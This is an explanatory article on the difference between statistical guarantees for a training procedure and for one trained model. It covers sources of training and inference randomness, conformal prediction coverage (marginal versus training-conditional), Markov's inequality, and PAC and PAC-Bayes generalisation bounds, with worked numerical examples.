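# Guarantees for a training procedure and guarantees for one trained model

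## Where chance enters a claim about a learned model

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input (a photograph, a patient's record, a question) into an output (a label, a forecast, a piece of text). A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values, adjusting them to reduce some measure of error on a collection of examples, and stopping by some rule. Here, "training procedure" covers everything that turns data into a model, including the architecture, the handling of the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), its settings and the stopping rule. One execution of the procedure is a training run. It produces a checkpoint, which is a saved, fixed set of weights. The deployed model is the checkpoint that a developer puts to use.

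Developers normally keep part of their data out of training and count how often the finished model errs on it. If these held-out examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the error rate on the held-out examples estimates the error rate on later inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract covers nothing else. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out data.

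A developer might announce that a system "fails with probability at most 1%". That claim is incomplete until we know what varies and what stays fixed. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) gave an early account of the difference between assessing a classifier and assessing a learning algorithm, using two imaginary products. One company trains a classifier for blood cells, builds it into an instrument and sells it, so the company needs that particular classifier to be accurate. Another sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that learns from the messages each user flags. Because this company ships a learning algorithm, it needs one that tends to produce good filters from data the company will never see.

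Dietterich's full taxonomy has nine questions. Eight concern a single field of application and arise from three choices: whether the subject is a classifier or an algorithm, whether the goal is to estimate accuracy or pick the better of two, and whether data is plentiful or scarce. The ninth is which of two algorithms will do better in new fields. With plenty of data, a fixed classifier's accuracy is easy to estimate using a separate test set and a binomial confidence interval. With little data there is no separate test set, so researchers often estimate how well the algorithm does when trained on sets of about that size, and they treat this estimate of the procedure's accuracy as the accuracy of the one classifier they have.

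### The sources of chance

Any training set is one of many samples the developer might have collected. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared this source of chance with others on five tasks in image analysis, language and biology. They varied one source at a time over 200 runs and held the rest constant. Resampling the data changed measured performance the most. The random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. However, each resampling changed the test examples along with the training examples, and a simple model of test-set noise accounted for most of the resulting spread.

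Most random choices within a training run come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the data, any random alterations of the training examples (such as flipping images left to right) and the random choices in techniques such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network during training. The search for good settings adds further randomness, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that it contributed about as much variance as the initial weights.

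Two training runs on graphics processors (GPUs) often produce different models even with the same data and the same seed, as *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports for image classifiers. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms, and parallel hardware may add them in whichever order its cores finish. The differences are tiny, but training magnifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained one small image classifier repeatedly, each time changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The finished models varied roughly as much as models with entirely different starting weights.

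Engineers can remove this hardware noise. Summers and Dinneen could switch it off in the library they tested, with a loss of about 15% in speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes deterministic low-level programs throughout training and use, with minimal overhead. Such controls may not carry over to other hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that different types of GPU can still yield models of similar accuracy with very different predictions. Even when a run is repeatable, its result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, and a different seed would have produced a different model.

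The test sample is a separate draw. Suppose a fixed model fails on exactly 1% of inputs and its developer tests it on 1,000 of them. The expected count is 10 failures with a standard deviation of about 3, so a measured rate between 0.4% and 1.6% would be unremarkable. Correlated errors widen the range. Rerunning the same questions does not reveal this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. The second is not reliably better, even if each model repeats its own answers on every run. Some systems also use a calibration sample, a held-out set from which the developer fixes a threshold, such as the confidence below which the system declines to answer. The draw of the calibration sample affects how the deployed system behaves as well as what anyone knows about it.

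Another source of chance is the input the model receives in use, such as the next blood sample or message. Every failure rate assumes a distribution for these inputs. If they differ in kind from the inputs used in training and testing, which is called distribution shift, the model has a different failure rate that the earlier test did not measure.

Language models add another source of chance because they draw each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the probabilities they compute. The same weights can therefore answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Wang separates the variance due to this sampling from the variance due to the choice of questions, and finds that sampling usually contributes more when one compares two models on the same questions. Setting the "temperature", which controls the spread of the draw, to zero should make the model always take the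 likeliest token, but the answers can still differ. In 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different texts among 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer; at the next, 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, and so the result. With programs that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

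The conditions under which a checkpoint runs affect what counts as "one model". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that identical inputs gave bit-for-bit identical output when the hardware type, the software, the number format and the division of work among processors stayed fixed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a measurement on a model of 7 billion weights in which changes in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A careful claim about a checkpoint therefore includes the conditions under which it runs.

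### Notation

The symbols below follow Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, with small changes. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the seed together with any other randomness in the run, hardware noise included. The run returns the model

f = A(D, ξ).

Let X be a new input from a stated distribution. The model risk is

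R(f) = the probability that f fails on X, with f held fixed.

Where failures come in degrees, R(f) is the average loss instead; where the model samples its answers, the probability covers that sampling too. The procedure risk is

E[R(f)] = the average of R(f) over the draws of D and ξ.

R(f) is random before the training run, because nobody yet knows which model the procedure will return, and afterward it is a fixed but usually unknown number. Luo and Barber treat evaluating R(f) and evaluating E[R(f)] as separate problems, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

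### Runs and inputs in one table

Both quantities appear in a table with a row for each possible training run and a column for each possible input. In the toy version below, all runs are equally likely, and so are all inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 20% |
| Run 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 40% |
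| Run 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0% |
| Run 4 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 20% |
| Column average | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% |

Each row average is the risk of one model, and each column average is the share of runs that fail on one input. The grand average, in the bottom right corner, is the procedure risk. A developer who trains once gets one row and can use a test set to fill in some of its cells.

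Dietterich describes the design of the DELVE project, which divided a large data set into several separate training sets and one test set, trained a model on each training set, and tested every model on the same examples. Researchers could then separate the variation in results due to the training set from the variation due to the individual test examples.

Now take 100 runs and 100 inputs, and put 100 failures among the 10,000 cells. The procedure risk is 1% wherever they go. Three arrangements are worth working through:

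- *Scattered failures.* Run 1 fails only on input 1, run 2 only on input 2, and so on down the diagonal.
- *One bad run.* Ninety-nine models never fail, and one fails on everything.
- *Shared failures.* Every model fails on the same single input and on nothing else.

A developer picks one of the 100 models at random, deploys it, and uses it 100 times on independently drawn inputs. With scattered failures, the model has a 1% chance of failing on each use, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With one bad run, the chance is only 1%, because failures occur only if the developer has picked the bad model. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases, since the first has 100 uses at 1% each and the second has a 1% chance of 100 failures.

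| Arrangement | Model risks | Share of runs failing, by input | Expected failures in 100 uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered failures | 1% for every model | 1% for every input | 1 | 63% |
| One bad run | 0% for 99 models, 100% for one | 1% for every input | 1 | 1% |
| Shared failures | 1% for every model | 100% for one input, 0% for 99 | 1 | 63% |

Which arrangement is preferable depends on the harm. If a single failure is a disaster, the arrangement where all the failures fall in one bad training run is by far the safest. If users can live with an occasional mistake but not with a system that never works, it is the only dangerous one. It is also the easiest to guard against, since a single test input exposes the bad model, whereas a model with a 1% chance of failing on each input has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 test inputs without a failure.

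The owner of one model has the same prospects whether failures are scattered or shared. The difference matters once a second model is available. A majority vote among three of the models is always right when failures are scattered, but neither voting nor retraining helps when they are shared. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, make the same point about hiring. If three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, it matters a good deal to the candidates whether the companies reject the same two.

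Real tables seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Toups and colleagues found this pattern in commercial systems from different companies, though these are not runs of one procedure. On one set of face images, three systems for recognising emotions failed on 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of inputs. All three failed on 6.6% of the images, compared with about 1.6% if their failures had been independent. Summers and Dinneen compared runs of a single procedure. Their classifiers were about 90% accurate, and two of them typically disagreed on 10.7% of inputs, compared with about 20% if their failures had never overlapped.

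Row averages can differ too, sometimes by a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs on a language model of 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. The share of questions on which the model never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs are too few to show how common such a gap is. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) used 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments and found that the results often did not follow a bell curve. Forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers did, and a good average did not reliably go with a narrow spread. These results are a milder version of the pattern in the one-bad-run table.

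### Four forms of claim

We can now give four precise versions of the vague statement that the failure probability is at most 1%. In them, ε is the tolerated failure rate and δ is the tolerated share of bad runs.

- *The average over runs and inputs is low:* E[R(f)] ≤ ε. This is a marginal guarantee, and it limits the grand average of the table.
- *Most runs give a low-risk model:* with probability at least 1 − δ over D and ξ, R(f) ≤ ε. This is a training-conditional guarantee, and it limits the share of rows whose average exceeds ε.
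- *This model has low risk:* R(f) ≤ ε for the checkpoint in hand. Only one row matters.
- *This model is correct on every input in a stated set.* No averaging takes place, and a single failing cell in that part of the row refutes the claim.

The procedure with one bad run satisfies a marginal guarantee with ε = 1% and a training-conditional guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1%. Both guarantees remain true for a developer who has the bad model, even though "this model has low risk" is false for that developer. When failures are shared, anyone who knows which input causes them can say before training that the resulting model will be correct on the other 99. When failures are scattered, the safe inputs differ from model to model, so nobody can identify them until the run is over.

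Claims about a single model often carry a probability too. When a developer tests a checkpoint and reports with 95% confidence that R(f) ≤ 1%, the 95% refers to the draw of the test sample. The method gives a true bound for at least 95% of the samples it might have used. This figure is easy to misread as a share of training runs or inputs. A claim about every input in a set needs no confidence level if it rests on a proof or an exhaustive check, but if the model samples its answers, the proof or check must cover every answer it could give.

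## What an average over training runs allows in a single model

A marginal guarantee limits the failure rate on average over training runs and inputs. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that replace a model's single answer with a set of answers, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. It shows how much one model's failure rate can vary under a marginal guarantee, because statisticians can work out the failure rates of these methods with almost no assumptions about the model or the data.

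### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model forecasts journey times, and its developer wants an interval around each forecast that contains the true time in 90% of cases. The tolerated rate of misses, or miscoverage, is α (alpha), here 10%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest method, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts and train the model on the first.
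2. Run the model on the second part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For each new input, output every value that lies within the threshold of the model's forecast.

With 19 calibration examples, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7 minutes, a forecast of 30 minutes becomes an interval from 23 to 37 minutes. When the new journey and the 19 calibration journeys come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors. It ranks among the 18 smallest with probability 90%, and the interval then contains the true time.

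The same steps work with any score for how badly a candidate answer fits the input, so a classifier can output a set of labels. They also work with any model, however poor. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, which makes the intervals wide, possibly infinite. A "failure" here means only that the set misses the true answer, so a predictor with a low failure rate can still be useless because its sets are very large.

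The guarantee is called marginal coverage:

P(the set for X contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability covers the labelled data, the seed and the new example together. To put this in the earlier notation, let f be the whole deployed predictor, threshold included, and let D be all the labelled data, calibration examples included. Then R(f) is the miscoverage given the training data, and marginal coverage is the same statement as

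E[R(f)] ≤ α.

Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, use this form to show the worst case it permits, in which a fraction α of training sets could lead to 0% coverage and the rest to 100%. The average miscoverage would be exactly α. At α = 10%, one developer in ten would have intervals that are always wrong, as in the earlier table where one model in 100 fails on everything.

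### Which methods rule out the worst case

Split conformal prediction does not train on the calibration examples, which is wasteful when data is scarce. Statisticians have developed three alternatives that use every example for training.

Full conformal prediction tests each candidate answer by adding the new input to the data with that answer attached and retraining the model. It keeps the candidate if the model's error on the new example is not unusually large compared with its errors on the other examples. Because the model is retrained for every candidate, the intervals don't come from a single trained model, and only the labelled data stays fixed.

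Jackknife+ trains n models, each on all but one of the n examples, and measures each model's error on the example left out. It then builds an interval for a new input from the models' n predictions for that input and the n errors. CV+ works the same way but splits the examples into K groups, called folds, and leaves out one fold at a time.

| Method | Training runs | Coverage guaranteed on average | Bound on miscoverage for most training sets |
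|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | Close to α with a large calibration set |
| Full conformal | One per candidate answer | 1 − α | None without further assumptions |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | None without further assumptions |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | Close to 2α with large folds |

The bound for split conformal prediction goes back to Vladimir Vovk in 2012. With probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled data,

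R(f) ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of calibration examples. Bian and Barber proved the corresponding result for CV+ with m examples in each fold:

R(f) ≤ 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ) / m).

Both hold for any data distribution and any training algorithm, including one that uses a random seed, as long as the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The CV+ bound is much weaker in practice. With α = 10% and ten folds of 1,000 examples each, it limits miscoverage to about 30% with 95% confidence. The bound doubles α because it has to hold however the folds' results depend on one another.

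For full conformal and jackknife+, Bian and Barber proved that no such bound is possible without further assumptions. Their result covers any data distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, as with continuous measurements. For every such distribution and every sample size n, there is a training algorithm whose miscoverage is at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least α − 6√(ln n / n). The algorithm is deterministic and ignores the order of the examples, as the marginal guarantees for these methods require. At α = 10%, this probability bound is positive only above about 38,000 examples. With a million examples, at least 7.7% of training sets lead to almost no coverage under this algorithm.

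Their algorithm for jackknife+ sorts the possible inputs into many equally likely groups and numbers them. To make a forecast, it adds the group number of the input to those of all its training examples, divides the total by the number of groups, and takes the remainder. If the remainder falls in roughly the first tenth of its possible values (for α = 10%), the algorithm forecasts zero, which is close enough to the truth to keep the errors moderate. Otherwise, its forecast is far too high.

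Suppose the developer leaves out each example in turn, trains on the rest, and tests on the example left out. The hand stops in the same place whichever example is missing, because the total always includes the same n group numbers. For about a tenth of data sets, the hand stops in the first tenth of the dial, and all n measured errors are moderate. For a new input, the hand stops in different places for different models, and about nine models in ten give the absurd forecast. The developer sees n reassuring errors, but the intervals are almost always wrong.

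This cannot happen in split conformal prediction, because no calibration example is used in training. Given the trained model, the calibration errors are independent draws from its error distribution. With enough of them, their 90th percentile will be close to the true one, so a bad training run produces large calibration errors and the intervals widen to match. In jackknife+, each example is used to train the models that are tested on the other examples, so the errors can all be misleading at once. CV+ keeps some of the protection, since the m errors within a fold are independent given the model trained without that fold. Jackknife+ is the case m = 1, with only one error from each model.

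Bian and Barber call their algorithms "extremely unrealistic", because one added example can transform the forecasts. To see whether ordinary methods have the same problem, they simulated ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They set the penalty close to zero, used 500 labelled examples and a 90% target, and ran 200 trials with each of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 input features. With a penalty that small, ridge regression is very unstable when the number of training examples is close to the number of features.

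With 500 features, full conformal and jackknife+ had miscoverage well above 10% in a large fraction of trials. With the other three feature counts, both stayed near 10%. Split conformal prediction trained on only 250 examples, so it was unstable at 250 features, but its miscoverage stayed near 10% there too. CV+ had miscoverage near 10% in the stable cases and well below 10% in the unstable one. The worst case in the theorem is artificial, but a milder version can occur with a standard method.

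### A calibration set of 1,000

In split conformal prediction with α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the threshold is the 901st smallest error, because 0.9 × 1,001 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901. For 95% confidence, Vovk's bound adds √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, to α, which limits the miscoverage to about 13.9%. The bound has the form of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

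The distribution of the deployed predictor's coverage can also be found exactly. Each calibration error corresponds to a share, the fraction of all possible errors that are no larger. If no two errors are ever equal, these shares behave like 1,000 numbers picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the data. The predictor's coverage is the 901st smallest share, which follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) proves the general form, in which the first parameter is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and the second is α(n + 1) rounded down. When some errors can be equal, coverage is at least as good as this distribution implies.

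Beta(901, 100) has a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Its 5th percentile is about 88.4%, so with 95% confidence the miscoverage is at most about 11.6%. The gap between the two calculations is widest for small calibration sets:

| Calibration examples | 95% limit on miscoverage, Hoeffding form | 95% limit, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 13.9% | 11.6% |
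| 10,000 | 11.2% | 10.5% |

Even so, about 48% of calibration sets of 1,000 examples give a predictor whose miscoverage exceeds the 10% target, usually by a small amount. A developer who wants 95% confidence that miscoverage is at most 10% needs a larger threshold. Hulsman's exact rule sets it at the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st. The Hoeffding form would require the 940th, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

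As Hulsman recounts, Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to build, from sorted observations, an interval that contains a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. Split conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to a model's errors.

Here the 95% refers only to the draw of the calibration set. Hulsman treats the fitted model as fixed, and the Beta law is the same for every model that training might have returned. The guarantee therefore still holds if the training run went badly, and it can fail only if the calibration set is unrepresentative.

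This stronger guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the data. Marginal coverage holds if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that bounds for a particular calibration set need independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the sample percentiles may not converge to the true ones.

### Fixing the run and fixing the input

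"Conditional coverage" can mean two things. Training-conditional coverage holds the labelled data fixed and averages over new inputs, as in a row of the earlier table of runs and inputs. Coverage conditional on the input holds the input fixed and averages over training sets, as in a column. A patient who asks whether an interval is reliable for someone with exactly her test results is asking about the second kind.

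Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Suppose 80% of patients belong to one group and 20% to another, and every training run produces intervals that cover the true value for everyone in the first group but only half of the second. Every run then has 90% coverage overall, which meets a 90% training-conditional guarantee, even though half the intervals for the smaller group are wrong. In the other direction, suppose one model in 100 fails on every input and the rest always succeed. Each input then has a 99% chance of success over the draw of the model, but anyone who has the bad model gets only failures.

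Coverage for every individual input is also much harder to guarantee. Bian and Barber cite proofs that, when inputs are continuous, no method can provide it for every data distribution unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. The developer will almost surely never see the same continuous input twice, so it has no direct evidence about errors at that input. The problem is easier when inputs fall into a few groups, because the developer can calibrate each group separately if it has enough examples. A similar approach works for coverage within each true class, such as patients who have the disease.

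### From an average to most runs

Outside conformal prediction there is usually no exact law for the risk of a single model. A developer who knows only the average can still use Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative. Let p be the share of training runs with a model risk above ε. Those runs contribute at least p × ε to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

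share of runs with R(f) > ε ≤ E[R(f)] / ε.

If the procedure risk is 1%, at most 10% of runs can produce a model that fails more than 10% of the time, and at most half can produce one that fails more than 2% of the time. For a threshold of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 100%, which rules nothing out.

To be 95% sure before training that the model's risk will be at most 1%, the developer needs an average risk across training runs of at most 0.05 × 1% = 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000. This is 20 times lower than the target for the single model. At 99% confidence, the average has to be 100 times lower than the target.

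The average alone does not allow a better rule. If just over 5% of runs had a risk slightly above 1% and the rest had none, the average would be barely above 0.05%, and the developer would miss the 95% target. Knowing how much the risk varies between runs can help a great deal. In the conformal example, to get miscoverage of at most 10% with 95% confidence from Markov's inequality, the developer would set α to 0.5%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold would then be the 996th smallest error, whereas the Beta law allows the developer to use the 916th.

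A bound that holds for most runs also implies a bound on the average. If the risk is at most ε in a share 1 − δ of runs, the other runs can at worst fail on every input, so the average is at most ε + δ − εδ, as Hulsman shows. A training-conditional guarantee with ε = 1% and δ = 5% thus allows a procedure risk of up to 5.95%, nearly six times the 1% that a marginal guarantee at the same ε would permit. The training-conditional guarantee is stronger for a typical run but does not limit the risk in the worst 5% of runs.

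### Recovering the guarantee from stability

Because their simulation showed instability, Bian and Barber asked whether assuming stability would be enough to give full conformal and jackknife+ a guarantee for one trained model. A training algorithm is stable if a small change in the data makes only a small change in the forecasts. Stability also helps with evaluating a procedure. Ruiting Liang and Barber answered yes later in 2023, and Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) describe their result in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*.

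Liang and Barber's condition concerns the average change in a forecast when the algorithm trains on m additional examples. Under this condition, slightly widened intervals have miscoverage close to α for most training sets. The condition is fairly weak, but it depends on the unknown data distribution as well as the algorithm. Pournaderi and Xiang note that it is unclear how to check the condition for practical models.

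Pournaderi and Xiang therefore make stronger assumptions that are easier to verify in some cases:

- *Uniform stability.* Removing any one example from any data set changes the forecast for every input by no more than a small amount. For their bounds to tighten as the data grows, this amount has to shrink faster than 1/√n. In ridge regression it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- *A close match between weights and forecasts.* Similar weights give similar forecasts, and different weights give different forecasts, within fixed proportions.
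- *No pile-up of errors.* The distribution of errors has a bounded density, so a small change in the threshold cannot change the coverage much.

With these assumptions, the intervals don't need to be widened. For ridge regression with bounded inputs and outputs, the bound on how far miscoverage exceeds α shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, compared with the slower n^(−1/5) under Liang and Barber's result. However, unlike Liang and Barber's bound, the new one also grows with the number of weights p, roughly as √(p ln p).

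These results cover little beyond simple models. The stability constant for ridge regression has the penalty in its denominator, so the results guarantee almost nothing for a regression with almost no penalty, like the one in the simulation. Neural networks generally violate the second assumption, since exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the forecasts. They also often have more weights than training examples, which makes a bound that grows with √p too loose to be useful.

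*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) studies a further complication, a distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to see older patients while the disease affects patients of any given age as before. An existing method restores marginal coverage by weighting each calibration error by how much more common that kind of input is in use than in the calibration data.

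Weighting the calibration examples also makes coverage vary more from one training set to another, because a few examples can count for much more than the rest and the threshold then depends on fewer effective observations. The two researchers showed this on four public data sets (wine quality, the age of abalone, the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant) with an 80% target. Average coverage was still protected, but coverage was far from 80% for more of the training sets.

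Pournaderi and Xiang's bound for split conformal prediction makes no assumption about the training algorithm. It requires the developer to know the ratio of each input's frequency in use to its frequency in the calibration data, and this ratio must never exceed some limit B. The leading term of the bound is proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. If some inputs are ten times as common in use, the developer needs about 100 times as many calibration examples to keep that term the same. Full conformal and jackknife+ also need the three stability assumptions. Developers usually have to estimate the ratio, and Pournaderi and Xiang show that errors in the estimate add a further term to the bound. None of these guarantees applies if the relation between inputs and answers changes too.

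## What "with probability 1 − δ" covers in generalisation bounds

Split conformal prediction can give a guarantee for one predictor because the developer keeps the calibration examples out of training. A generalisation bound needs no held-out examples. It limits a model's failure rate on new inputs using its failure rate on the training examples, plus an allowance for the training procedure having picked the model for doing well on those examples. Most of these bounds hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", but this probability covers different things in different bounds.

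### The two numbers in a PAC bound

The standard form comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D, R(f) ≤ ε.

This has the form of a training-conditional guarantee. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, a failure rate over inputs, and "probably" refers to δ, a probability over training samples.

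Developers rarely fix ε in advance. They choose δ, train the model, and compute a limit from the training error, the number of examples n, and some measure of how much freedom the procedure had in choosing the model. This freedom matters a great deal. Take n = 50,000 and δ = 5%. For a model fixed before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true failure rate at most 0.5 percentage points above the rate on the examples. If the procedure instead picks from N candidates after seeing the data, a limit that holds for all N at once adds

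√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a million candidates, the formula adds 1.3 percentage points. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and for that many the formula adds more than 1,400 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no better than a trivial limit, such as a failure rate of 100%.

A uniform-convergence bound is a limit that holds for every model in a class. The size of a class can be measured in better ways than counting its members, but Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) point out that the bound must still cover the worst model in the class, which makes a useful limit hard to obtain. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) showed that in some example settings with very many weights, every uniform-convergence bound is vacuous. The bounds in the rest of this section depend instead on which models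 the training procedure tends to return.

### From the average run to one model

Suppose the training procedure ends with a random choice. It uses the data D to compute a distribution Q over models, then draws the model f from Q. In the earlier notation, this draw is part of ξ. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, order the possible bounds by how specific they are:

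| Kind of bound | Failure rate it limits | What δ covers |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | The average over data sets, models and inputs | There is no δ |
| PAC-Bayes | The average over models drawn from Q, and over inputs, for the actual data set | The data set |
| Single-draw | The rate for the one model drawn from Q | The data set and the draw of the model |

A bound in expectation is a marginal guarantee, and a single-draw bound is a training-conditional one. A PAC-Bayes bound lies between them because it holds the data fixed but averages over the models that data could have produced.

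The classic bound in expectation is

E[R(f)] ≤ E[R̂(f)] + √(I / 2n),

where R̂(f) is the error of f on the training data and I is the mutual information between the model and the data. Roughly, I measures how much the finished model reveals about the particular examples it was trained on. It is zero for a procedure that ignores its data. With I = 5,000 and n = 50,000, the formula adds about 22 percentage points.

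A developer usually can't compute I, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. The bound is more useful for studying algorithms, because researchers can replace I with a larger quantity that they understand. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recount how researchers did this for a noisy version of gradient descent and showed that generalisation depends partly on how much the gradients differ between examples.

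### The PAC-Bayes bound, worked through

PAC-Bayes uses two distributions over models, a prior P and a posterior Q. The developer chooses P without looking at the examples used in the bound, but Q can depend on those examples in any way. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) warns against confusing Q with a Bayesian posterior. The bound holds even if the prior is inaccurate, though a poor choice makes it loose.

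The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over models f drawn from Q.

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if Q favours models that were very unlikely under P. A version for two failure rates, written in small letters, is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Let R̂(Q) be the average training error of models drawn from Q, and R(Q) their average model risk. One of the tightest standard forms of the bound is due to Seeger and Maurer, and Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, restate it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D, for every Q at once,

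kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Take n = 50,000, KL(Q‖P) = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and an average training error of 2%:

1. The confidence term is ln(2 × 223.6 / 0.05), or about 9.1.
2. The right-hand side is (5,000 + 9.1) / 50,000, or about 0.1002.
3. The largest p for which kl(0.02‖p) is at most 0.1002 is about 15.1%.

With 95% confidence over the draw of the data, models drawn from Q fail on at most 15.1% of inputs on average. David McAllester's older form of the bound adds √(0.1002/2) to the training error, which gives 24.4%.

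Nearly all of the gap between 2% and 15.1% comes from the divergence:

| KL(Q‖P) | Limit on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 15.1% |
| 50,000 | 67.1% |

Confidence costs very little by comparison. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the limit by about 0.02 percentage points.

A divergence of 5,000 is small for a neural network. If the possible models formed a finite list and Q put all its probability on one model f, the divergence would be ln(1/P(f)). A value of 5,000 would then correspond to describing the model in about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, whereas a million 32-bit weights take up four million bytes before compression.

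Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, a developer can search for the Q that gives the lowest limit without weakening the guarantee. But the limit applies only to the average error over Q. If that average is 15.1%, Markov's inequality implies that up to about 30% of the models under Q could fail on more than half of all inputs.

### One model drawn from Q

Single-draw bounds are also called disintegrated bounds, because they break up the average over Q. Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret introduced them in 2007, as did Olivier Catoni, and Omar Rivasplata and colleagues gave a general version in 2020. For the kl form, the argument has three steps:

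1. Draw a model from the prior P. Since P does not depend on the data, the model's training error is an ordinary average of n independent trials. It follows that exp(n × kl(R̂(f)‖R(f))) is at most 2√n on average.
2. Draw the model from Q instead. This makes each model more or less likely by a factor of Q(f)/P(f). Dividing the quantity in step 1 by this factor cancels the change, so the average is still at most 2√n.
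3. A quantity that is never negative exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D and of f from Q,

kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)) ≤ [ln(Q(f)/P(f)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The training error and failure rate in the bound are now those of the model the developer has drawn. The logarithm of Q(f)/P(f) for that model replaces the KL divergence, which averages this logarithm over models drawn from Q.

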